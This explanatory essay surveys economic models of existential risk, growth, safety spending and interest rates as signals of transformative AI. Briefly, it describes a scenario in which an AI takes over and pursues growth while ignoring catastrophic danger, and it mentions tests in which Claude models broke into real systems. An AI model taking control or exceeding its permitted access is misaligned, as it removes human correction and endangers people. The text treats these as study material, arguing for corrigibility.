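Growth can change the danger itself, which calculations of acceptable risk take as given when they compare it with the gain. A richer society has more powerful technologies, but it can also spend more on protection against them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which revises a model Aschenbrenner published in 2020, concludes that faster growth across all technologies usually makes humanity's long-run survival more likely, even if each new technology adds to the danger.

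### Why moving faster can lower total risk

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The probability that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X, the cumulative risk, is the hazard rate added up over all future years.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a technological stage in which the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year, after which it is safe. If this takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the chance falls to 22 percent. Faster progress also lowers the risk if the hazard rate rises within the stage, because humanity spends half as long at every level. In that case, people living through the acceleration would see the danger rise faster and might wrongly conclude that the acceleration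 had made survival less likely.

If technology stopped advancing during the dangerous stage, the hazard rate would never fall, and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to how it was in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

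This argument is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today could still prefer slower growth if it moved the most dangerous years beyond those people's lifetimes. The argument also requires a safe stage, because if the hazard rate never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

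Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect a safe stage. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a fraction x of it. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing risky products. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. Society could then lower the hazard rate without consuming less, by putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

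A planner decides how much to give up. Cutting consumption by 1 percent costs 1 percent of a year's consumption and lowers the hazard rate by about β percent. If V is the value of humanity's future, measured in years of current consumption, the benefit is β percent of δ × V. The planner keeps cutting until cost and benefit are equal, which happens when

δ = 1/(β × V).

For example, if β is 2 and the value of the future, V, is 250 years of consumption, the planner holds the hazard rate at 0.2 percent a year. If V doubles, the planner cuts the rate to 0.1 percent. V rises as people get richer, for the same reason that the value of a year of life rises in Jones's calculations.

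While society is poor, the hazard rate is below this limit even without any sacrifices, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger rises with technology. Once the hazard rate reaches the limit, the planner starts spending, and the danger falls as V grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution. Faster growth moves society along the curve sooner. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner describes the total risk as the area under this curve, which faster growth makes smaller. The prospect of faster growth also justifies more spending on safety now, because it makes the future more valuable.

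Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. In this model, this requires γ to be greater than 1, which also puts a ceiling on utility. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the cumulative risk still grows without limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, technology growth of 2 percent a year and a hazard rate that is 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years. The probability of survival is then about 65 percent. Their formulas imply that the fraction of potential output that people consume eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, so nearly all potential output eventually goes to safety. Consumption still grows, but by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on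 reducing existential risk in 2020. They consider this a great underestimate of the total sacrifice, since regulation also has costs, but the total is surely nowhere near most of output.

In this example, a sudden ten-year advance in all technology would raise the probability of survival by only 0.7 percentage points, while halving the hazard rate in every future year would raise it from 65 to about 81 percent (the square root of 0.65). Even if the model is right, growth is therefore a weak substitute for measures that reduce the danger directly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also predicts that richer societies will "pivot to safety", but argues that this is a reason to give safety more weight relative to growth.

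### When faster growth raises the risk

Acceleration can raise the total risk of catastrophe if safety does not speed up with technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years, while protective policies and tools reduce the hazard rate by a factor of (1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology advances. If the hazard rate starts at 10 percent a year and technology stands still (k = 0), the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 10 percent. With k = 0.5 it is 18 percent, and with k of 1 or more a catastrophe is certain.

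Laws, treaties and AI safety research may well develop at their own pace in this way. In the scenario that Gan builds from the AI Futures Project's judgments, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative risk, because the first models are not very dangerous. Safety research during that year cuts the hazard from all later models by 64 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. But the forecasters supplied the 75 and 40 percent figures, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match them, so the scenario illustrates how a pause could help but is not evidence that it would.

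The effect of acceleration also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, or from developing it, which they call transition risk. A nuclear stockpile is dangerous every year it exists, whereas a risky experiment is dangerous once. If ten experiments each carry the same risk whether people run them in one year or over ten, speed doesn't change the total risk, though never running them would avoid it. If running them closer together makes each one riskier, speed increases the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make transition risk proportional to the pace of development raised to a power ζ. Without a policy response, doubling the pace when ζ is 2 makes the hazard rate four times as high for half as long, which doubles the cumulative risk.

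A good policy response makes acceleration safer. Once society is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1),

which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. This generous limit depends on each safety measure covering many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens does this, but protective equipment that every laboratory needs for itself does not.

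In the revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that consumption and safety do not trade off below this rate. 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that growth can become more dangerous above some speed if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

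A simple calculation without any policy response shows how much this matters for AI. Suppose that existing technology creates a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. New development adds a second hazard, which is proportional to the square of the growth rate and is also 0.1 percent a year when growth is 2 percent. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe over the time it takes technology to improve tenfold.

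| Growth rate of technology | Years to improve tenfold | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 461 | 39% |
| 1% | 230 | 25% |
| 2% | 115 | 21% |
| 5% | 46 | 28% |
| 10% | 23 | 45% |
| 30% | 8 | 82% |

In this example, raising growth from 1 to 2 percent is safer, but raising it from 2 to 30 percent is disastrous. If the added hazard were only proportional to growth, 30 percent would be the safest rate in the table. The paper supports speed only up to the risk-minimizing rate, though 2PM takes it as a case for speed in general. Nobody has measured that rate, and we can infer little from ordinary growth about what would happen at the rates people predict for transformative AI.

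Poor coordination can undermine the argument even if all danger is state risk. Carl Shulman, quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the 2020 model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Under the planner's rule, a developer or government that counts only a tenth of humanity's loss acts as if V were a tenth as large, and so tolerates a hazard rate ten times as high. Competition can make this worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies deciding whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and find that in a large enough market they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

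Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their conclusion, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also stress that their result is not a case against regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

Other critics questioned the formula for the hazard rate. According to *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's critique, he objected that the 2020 version ties danger to consumption, when technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. The later versions do make technology the source. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls the original formula a vast simplification and its conclusions "not very robust". Aschenbrenner warned in the 2020 paper that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the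 economy and returns to safety research diminish quickly.

The link between growth and danger therefore starts out positive in this model by assumption, because α is greater than zero. It turns negative only because β exceeds α and a planner responds to rising wealth. Given those two conditions, the shorter dangerous period follows almost automatically. Whether β exceeds α for advanced AI is an open question. A pessimist about alignment would say that no feasible sacrifice would be enough, short of not building it.

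### An economy run by AI that ignores the danger

Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if nobody responds. In this scenario, an AI takes over with good intentions, but its goals become fixed before anyone discovers that growth is dangerous. It keeps expanding the economy and spends nothing on safety. Growiec and Prettner assume that the hazard rate is

m = ε × ln C,

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and ε measures the strength of the link. If ε is 0.001, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.07 percentage points to the annual risk. This is a much weaker link than a hazard rate that doubles whenever consumption does.

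If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, then ln C = gt and the hazard rate after t years is εgt. The probability of surviving that long is

e^(−εgt²/2),

and adding this up over all future years gives the expected survival time:

√(π/(2εg)).

For ε = 0.001, expected survival is about 177 years at 5 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent. Growing six times as fast shortens it by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. The table adds two other measures calculated from the same formula.

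| Growth rate | Expected survival | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving until consumption has risen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 177 years | 78% | 62% |
| 30% | 72 years | 22% | 92% |

The last column shows Trammell and Aschenbrenner's effect. The faster economy is more likely to reach any given level of wealth because it spends less time getting there. But in this scenario no level of wealth is safe, so extinction is eventually certain and faster growth only makes it happen sooner. The two models differ mainly in what happens at high levels of wealth.

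The survival times also depend on initial consumption. A starting value of 1 puts people at bare subsistence, where the hazard rate is zero. If consumption started at 47,000 times subsistence, the level that Growiec and Prettner's welfare results imply, expected survival would be about 72 years at 5 percent growth and 47 years at 30 percent.

In another version, the hazard rate levels off at a maximum as the economy grows. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner would accept a maximum of about 1.7 percent a year if γ is 1, but only 0.009 percent if γ is 1.5. The second figure is probably much too low, because the welfare calculations behind it also put an implausibly high value on a year of life.

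Growiec and Prettner's scenario ends in certain extinction because they assume that growth is dangerous and that nobody does anything about the danger. They expect that an AI whose goals people could still correct would take the danger into account, so the risk should rise and fall as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The scenario is therefore mainly an argument for keeping AI corrigible.

### How much to spend on safety

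In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much people should spend on AI safety now, which neither model addresses. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. Jones uses the Covid response to give a sense of scale and does not claim that it was optimal.

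His main argument again values an American life at about $10 million. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, a person would pay

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000,

which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the risk materializes within 20 years, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year. The calculation counts only the lives of people already alive.

But $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore writes the best share of income to spend, s, as

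s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the result is 1.8 percent.

In a fuller model, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk. Safety spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, he calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In the published chapter, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most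 of the scenarios he considers.

The January 2025 draft appears to overstate these amounts, because it combines a value of life measured in years of consumption with spending measured in ten-year periods. In its main case, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each. A society that counted only existing lives should therefore spend nothing in this case, instead of the draft's 15.8 percent.

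Spending 1 percent of GDP may still be justified, depending on how much it lowers the risk. Over ten years it would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would have to lower the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, roughly two and a half times what the same money achieves in the draft's main case. The required reduction is about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk, but less than a hundredth of a 10 percent risk. The larger someone thinks the danger is, the less confidence in safety research they need to support the spending.

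In Jones's model, the risk does not depend on growth. Faster growth matters only because it makes people richer and their future lives more valuable, so it always strengthens the case for spending to reduce the risk. If faster growth also raised the risk, the case would be stronger still, but a model with a fixed risk can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Waiting to learn about irreversible harm

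Besides paying for protection, society can control how quickly it adopts a dangerous technology. Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast different sectors should adopt such a technology while people are still learning about its risks. In their model, a more productive technology does proportionally more damage in a disaster but is no more likely to cause one.

Learning favors waiting when people cannot undo the harm. Suppose a technology would bring a sector gains of 10 a year for 20 years, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful and would cost 30 a year instead. Researchers will find out which after one year. If the sector can never abandon the technology, adopting it at once has an expected value of

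0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 600 = 40.

Waiting a year is worth 0.8 × 190 = 152, because the sector then adopts only if the technology is safe. If the sector could abandon a harmful technology after the first year, adopting at once would be worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 30 = 154, slightly more than waiting. Immediate adoption has a positive expected value whether or not the sector can reverse it, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it even when waiting is far better.

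Adoption should be gradual because the possible damage differs between sectors. Sectors with little to lose can adopt early, and others can follow as time without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If a technology has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause disasters at a rate of 20 percent a year, five years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance that it is dangerous to 27 percent. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best adoption path typically starts slowly and then accelerates.

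Their most surprising result is that faster growth in the new technology can justify slower adoption. If both gains and damages in the example grow by 5 percent a year, waiting still gives up an expected gain of only 8 in the first year, but the expected damage it avoids rises from 120 to 198. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), the formula for the damage a sector should tolerate contains the difference between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. As growth approaches the discount rate, damage far in the future counts almost as much as damage today.

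This result depends heavily on how damages scale with the technology's productivity. The 2023 working paper stated it for damages proportional to productivity gains, and the published version adds that the damages must also be large. If damages stayed the same however productive the technology became, faster growth would increase the benefits lost with each year of delay but not the possible harm, so it would favor earlier adoption.

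Companies adopt the technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating all sectors alike helps, but generally not enough, because it can't delay adoption only in the sectors where the potential damage is greatest.

Waiting is less useful if people can learn about harms only by using the technology. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of a study by Joshua Gans (2024), slowing AI down makes no sense for such harms if people can reverse its introduction. Job losses may be an example. Extinction is the opposite case because it is irreversible and would leave nobody to learn from it. Evidence about that danger has to come from smaller failures, such as the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A slower pace gives developers more time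 to act on one failure before they build the next model.

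## What interest rates can reveal about growth and extinction

People would have less reason to save if they expected extinction or expected to be much richer soon. When savings become scarce, borrowers have to offer more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that either prospect should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). Bond prices might therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI.

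### Why riches and extinction both raise interest rates

Consider someone deciding whether to save one more unit of consumption for a year. By then it will have earned interest at a rate r, but three things reduce its value to the saver. People are impatient, with a discount rate of ρ. Humanity may have gone extinct, with a hazard rate of δ per year. And if consumption grows at a rate g, marginal utility falls by about γ percent for each percent of growth. The person is willing to save only if interest makes up for all three:

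r = ρ + δ + γg.

With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3 percent. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that raises global growth above 30 percent a year. Growth that fast would lift the rate to at least 31 percent. In a forum post earlier than the paper, they noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5 percent.

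### One rate, two explanations

The table applies the formula with ρ at 1 percent.

| Expected growth | Extinction hazard per year | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| 10% | 8% | 19% | 29% |

If γ is 1, a real rate of 11 percent could mean that investors expect a boom, or that they expect ordinary growth and a very high risk of extinction. Any other combination of growth and hazard that adds up to 10 percent would also fit. Economists call this an identification problem, because one number cannot determine two unknowns. If investors expect both a boom and a high hazard, the rate is higher than either would make it alone.

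Expecting a boom and expecting extinction should both raise interest rates, but their effects on share prices could cancel out. A boom might raise companies' profits, while extinction would make their shares worthless. Even the effect of a boom is uncertain, since higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. Chow and colleagues add that the winning company might not be listed, or might have promised to give its largest profits away.

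Comparing several assets solves only part of the identification problem. Extinction would make every asset worthless, and Andrews and Farboodi point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that extreme abundance could do the same, because nobody would need an extra dollar. Comparing asset prices therefore can't show which of these extremes has become more likely, though it can help separate both from ordinary economic news. If either extreme becomes more likely, two bonds that mature on the same date lose value in the same proportion, so a change in the ratio of their prices must have another cause.

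### When the danger is greatest in rich futures

The formula assumes that investors know how fast consumption will grow. If they are uncertain, a bond's price depends on how much they would value the payment in each possible future. A correlation between prosperity and danger then makes interest rates less informative.

Take the earlier example with two futures, and suppose that its consumption levels describe the world 20 years from now. With γ = 1, a bond that pays one unit of consumption at that time is worth, before adjusting for impatience,

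0.6 × 0.99 / 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.80 / 10 = 0.396 + 0.032 = 0.428.

With ρ at 1 percent, this price implies a real rate of 5.2 percent a year. The low-capability future accounts for 93 percent of the price, because one more unit means little to people who already consume ten times as much as today. Average potential consumption grows by about 8 percent a year in this example. Putting that average into the formula would give a rate of 9 percent, even without any extinction risk.

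If neither future were dangerous, the rate would be 5.10 percent. An 8.6 percent chance of extinction in both futures would raise it to 5.55 percent. But if the same average risk comes from a 1 percent chance in the poorer future and a 20 percent chance in the richer one, the rate is only 5.24 percent. Most of the danger is in the richer future, where the bond had little value anyway, so the risk adds 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.45. If Jones is right that prosperity and danger are correlated across futures, investors could be seriously worried about extinction without much effect on interest rates.

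### Evidence from past interest rates

Some data support the growth half of the argument. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. They adjusted these yields for the risk of government default and compared them with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Real rates were 0.60 to 0.65 percentage points higher in countries and years where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth. In a larger sample of up to 89 countries, where they estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only 0.19 points.

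Changes over time are more convincing evidence because they remove lasting differences between countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test for causation using announcements of new patents, but that test was still in progress in the 2023 draft. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the paper again finds a positive relationship across countries, whereas earlier research by others had found a modest or negative one.

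Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so extending their estimates to growth of 30 percent relies on the theory. The estimated rise in interest rates, half a point per point of growth, is also smaller than the formula predicts with γ = 1. At the lower figure, 10 percent growth would raise the rate to about 6 percent instead of 11.

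For extinction risk, the evidence is indirect. The best of it concerns people who learned something about their own life expectancy:

- In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available.
- Also in Malawi, people who learned that they had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in crops and livestock.
- People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
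- In Sri Lanka, a sudden fall in maternal deaths between 1946 and 1953 led to 3 percent more schooling for each additional year of life expectancy.

These studies show that people invest less in a future they may not live to see. None of them measures interest rates, and a person who expects to die but others to survive may still save for their children. Studies of nuclear fear during the Cold War would be closer to the question, but accounts of their results conflict. The forum post reports that people who were more afraid saved less, while the 2023 draft reports the opposite for most of these results. The post also reports that a literature search found essentially no evidence on the relationship between extinction risk and real interest rates.

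### Real rates in late 2026

Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.95 percent in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), and the 30-year yield was 3.02 percent on August 20 (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). Both yields were 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, just before Chow and colleagues published their post, which argued that investors were decisively rejecting the idea of transformative AI within ten years.

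Rates have nearly doubled since then, but they are still far below what they would be if investors confidently expected a boom. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for five years and then jumps to 30 percent for the next five. If investors were certain of this, and γ were 1, the ten-year real rate would be 17 percent. If they gave the jump a 50 percent chance, the rate would be nearly 8 percent.

Smaller probabilities are harder to rule out. If AI were responsible for the entire 1.35 percentage point increase in interest rates since 2022, that increase would be consistent with either a 17 percent chance of the five-year boom or a 13 percent chance of extinction within ten years. Most people would consider either probability alarming or thrilling.

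The increase probably has other causes. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Ten-year yields then rose, and Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase between February and September was in real rates. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets might be responding to AI companies' spending plans, although oil prices had added to the increase. Heavy investment can raise rates because companies compete for savings, whatever households believe about growth or extinction.

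Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news explains the long-term rise in the natural rate, the short-term real rate that remains once temporary disturbances have passed. By their estimate, it has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If AI were the reason, the rate should have risen around the release of important models, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day periods around these releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall increase, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

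Rates can also stay low when expected growth is high. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from investment in AI that long-term growth will average about 7 percent a year, but with substantial risk. In their model, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people save more when they are unsure how well they will do.

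### New goods and longer lives

The writer Nicholas Decker objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", because it also brings the new products that Houlden thought could raise the ceiling on well-being. Decker argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that a dollar might buy so much more enjoyment in the future that people would want to save more, which could lower real rates as transformative AI approached.

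Chow and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle and cite a model by Trammell in which new products keep marginal utility high forever. The real rate depends on the size of this effect. If growth of 10 percent a year reduced marginal utility by only 2 percent a year, the real rate would be 3 percent, the same as with ordinary growth and γ = 1. In the past, new products seem to have slowed the decline in marginal utility without stopping it.

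Longer life may be an exception. If AI made it possible to buy extra decades of healthy life, money would be worth more, and people who expected this would save for it. The effect would depend on the price, since a cheap treatment would require little saving.

This objection affects only the growth term. Extinction would still make saving pointless, whatever new goods might have become available. If new goods canceled the growth term, the identification problem would disappear and the real rate would equal impatience (ρ) plus the extinction hazard. With ρ at 1 percent, a real rate of 2.95 percent would then imply a hazard of 1.95 percent a year, or an 18 percent chance of extinction over ten years, so today's rates would not be reassuring.

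Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) also objects that owners of capital rarely capture most of the gains from fundamental inventions, and that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite great technological progress. But the savings argument requires only that people expect to consume more, not that capital owners get the gains. Chow and colleagues think historical rates fell partly because governments became less likely to default.

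### Saving and trading before a catastrophe

A higher risk of extinction should make spending somewhat more attractive, because money spent today brings enjoyment whether or not humanity survives, while savings are useful only if it does. People might still keep their savings even if they thought extinction was likely, since they could reasonably plan only for survival. They also might not react to a risk of one or two percent a year. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates would rise even if households ignored the risk entirely, provided that investors in financial markets took it into account.

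Fear of a lesser catastrophe has the opposite effect, because people who expect to survive a disaster but be left poor have a strong reason to save. AI could cause either kind of catastrophe, and if investors fear both, the effects on interest rates may partly cancel.

Investors who take extinction seriously also have trouble profiting from it. The obvious trade is to sell long-term bonds short, which pays if interest rates rise. If the real rate on a 30-year bond with a single final payment rose from 3 to 6 percent, its price would fall by 59 percent. But the trader earns this profit only if other investors become equally worried while there is still time to spend the money, and gets nothing if extinction comes as a surprise.

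Someone who expects extinction can benefit from borrowing money and spending it at once, even if nobody else comes to agree with them. But lenders limit how much people can borrow without collateral, and the borrower must repay if humanity survives. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction before the loan is due therefore has a 90 percent chance, by their own estimate, of having to repay it. A bet on growth is easier to profit from because the trader would be alive to collect, although the winnings would matter less if everyone were rich. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong about transformative AI, traders could make at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. That potential profit is a good reason to think traders would correct a large mistake about growth, but a weaker reason to think they would correct one about extinction.

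### Competition for wealth

Other models produce high or low rates for different reasons. In Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect AI to replace human labor and to provide its services to them in proportion to their wealth. They therefore compete to accumulate wealth before AI replaces labor, and they accept lower productive returns on capital because owning it also gives them a larger share of AI services. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition.

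Interest rates were well below 10 percent in December 2026. The two-year US government bond yielded 4.86 percent even before subtracting inflation (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Investors may not expect such a race, or may expect it much later. If rates did reach 10 percent, Maresca's model would offer a third explanation besides growth and extinction.

Maresca has since described how the opposite could happen. In his newer model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth toward people who invest in risky assets. Workers who own no AI shares have no hedge against losing income to AI, so they may become poorer even as the economy booms. If these workers' saving determines the price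 of safe bonds, yields fall.

Chow and colleagues had answered a simpler version of this point in their forum post. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so the newly rich would dominate, and that 30 percent growth would have to benefit almost everyone. Maresca's model casts doubt on the first argument, because the rich may put their money into shares and leave others to set the price of safe bonds.

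### What happened around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied these questions by looking at how investors responded to news about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect more growth or more danger. In an earlier version limited to releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi had also found that yields fell.

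Bond yields move for many reasons, so they compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the period from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, a change as large as the real one would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, this rose to 13 percent. The evidence for a fall is good but not overwhelming.

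The pattern across releases makes coincidence less likely. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. In the shorter period, larger revisions toward an earlier date also tended to go with larger falls in yields, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds.

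In the simplest model, with γ = 2, each release on average lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. A point of growth affects the interest rate twice as much as a point of hazard, and the change in rates alone can't show which of the two fell. Both explanations are hard to believe in full. Across 30 releases, they would add up to a drop of about 1.5 points in expected growth, or of 2.9 points in the annual probability of extinction or extreme abundance, which would require that probability to have started at 2.9 percent or higher. The ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked bond prices also changed at longer maturities, which rules out a change in the probability of extreme outcomes as the only cause.

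Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations in which good AI news lowers yields without lowering expected growth. One is Maresca's newer model. Another is that AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain, which increases the supply of savings. A third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

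Building on their method, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall around releases of proprietary models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect downloadable models to spread AI's gains more widely, since yields would then depend on who becomes rich as well as on how fast the economy grows.

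## Hedging and insurance against losses that hit everyone

Who becomes rich from AI also determines which investments can protect people against losses from AI. A hedge is an asset or contract that pays in the futures where its holder most needs the money. It works only if money is still useful when the hedge pays, the holder is alive to spend it, and whoever owes the money can still pay.

A claim that promises one unit of consumption in a particular future is therefore worth

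value = P × S × R × u′(c).

P is the probability of that future, S is the buyer's chance of surviving in it, and R is the fraction of the promised payment that the payer can deliver. With γ = 2, the marginal utility u′(c) equals 1/c², so someone who consumes twice as much gets a quarter of the benefit from an extra unit.

The table applies the formula to the earlier two-future example, assuming the payer always pays (R = 1). In the last row, the AI boom makes other people rich but leaves this investor with half of today's consumption.

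| Future in which the claim pays | Probability | Chance of survival | Buyer's consumption | Marginal utility | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.264 |
| High capability, shared boom | 0.4 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| High capability, investor left behind | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.28 |

A unit of money is worth about 44 times more at a consumption of 1.5 than at 10. A claim on the shared boom is therefore worth about an eightieth as much as a claim on the low-capability future, although the boom is two-thirds as likely. AI shares might be an excellent investment for someone who expects the boom, but they provide very little insurance. For an investor whom the boom leaves behind, money is worth nine times more than in the low-capability future, so the same shares do provide insurance.

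Misalignment danger cuts the value of a claim that pays out in the high-capability future by 20 percent, but cuts the value of a claim that pays out in the other future by only 1 percent. If prosperity and danger were uncorrelated, both claims would lose 8.6 percent. The correlation therefore makes it harder for people to protect themselves against being left out of a boom.

A loss that hits everyone can also ruin the insurer that is supposed to cover it. Insurance companies invest their customers' premiums, so a disaster that harmed all their customers at once would probably reduce the value of those investments too. A worker who fears losing income to AI would do better to own a stake in a company that profits from AI than to hold a policy from an insurer that AI might bankrupt.

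### A boom that leaves most investors behind

An asset-pricing paper from April 2026, which describes itself as AI-generated, examines how fear of being left behind would affect stock prices. Its model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by half. The owners of private AI capital take most of the gains. The ordinary household's share of consumption halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter.

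Dividends on publicly traded AI shares more than triple in a singularity, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. The paper assumes risk aversion of γ = 4, which makes a dollar about 3.2 times as useful to the household after its consumption falls. AI shares pay the most when the household most needs money, so the household will pay a high price for them.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that end in extinction | Price of AI shares (years of dividends) | Price of other shares (years of dividends) |
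|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
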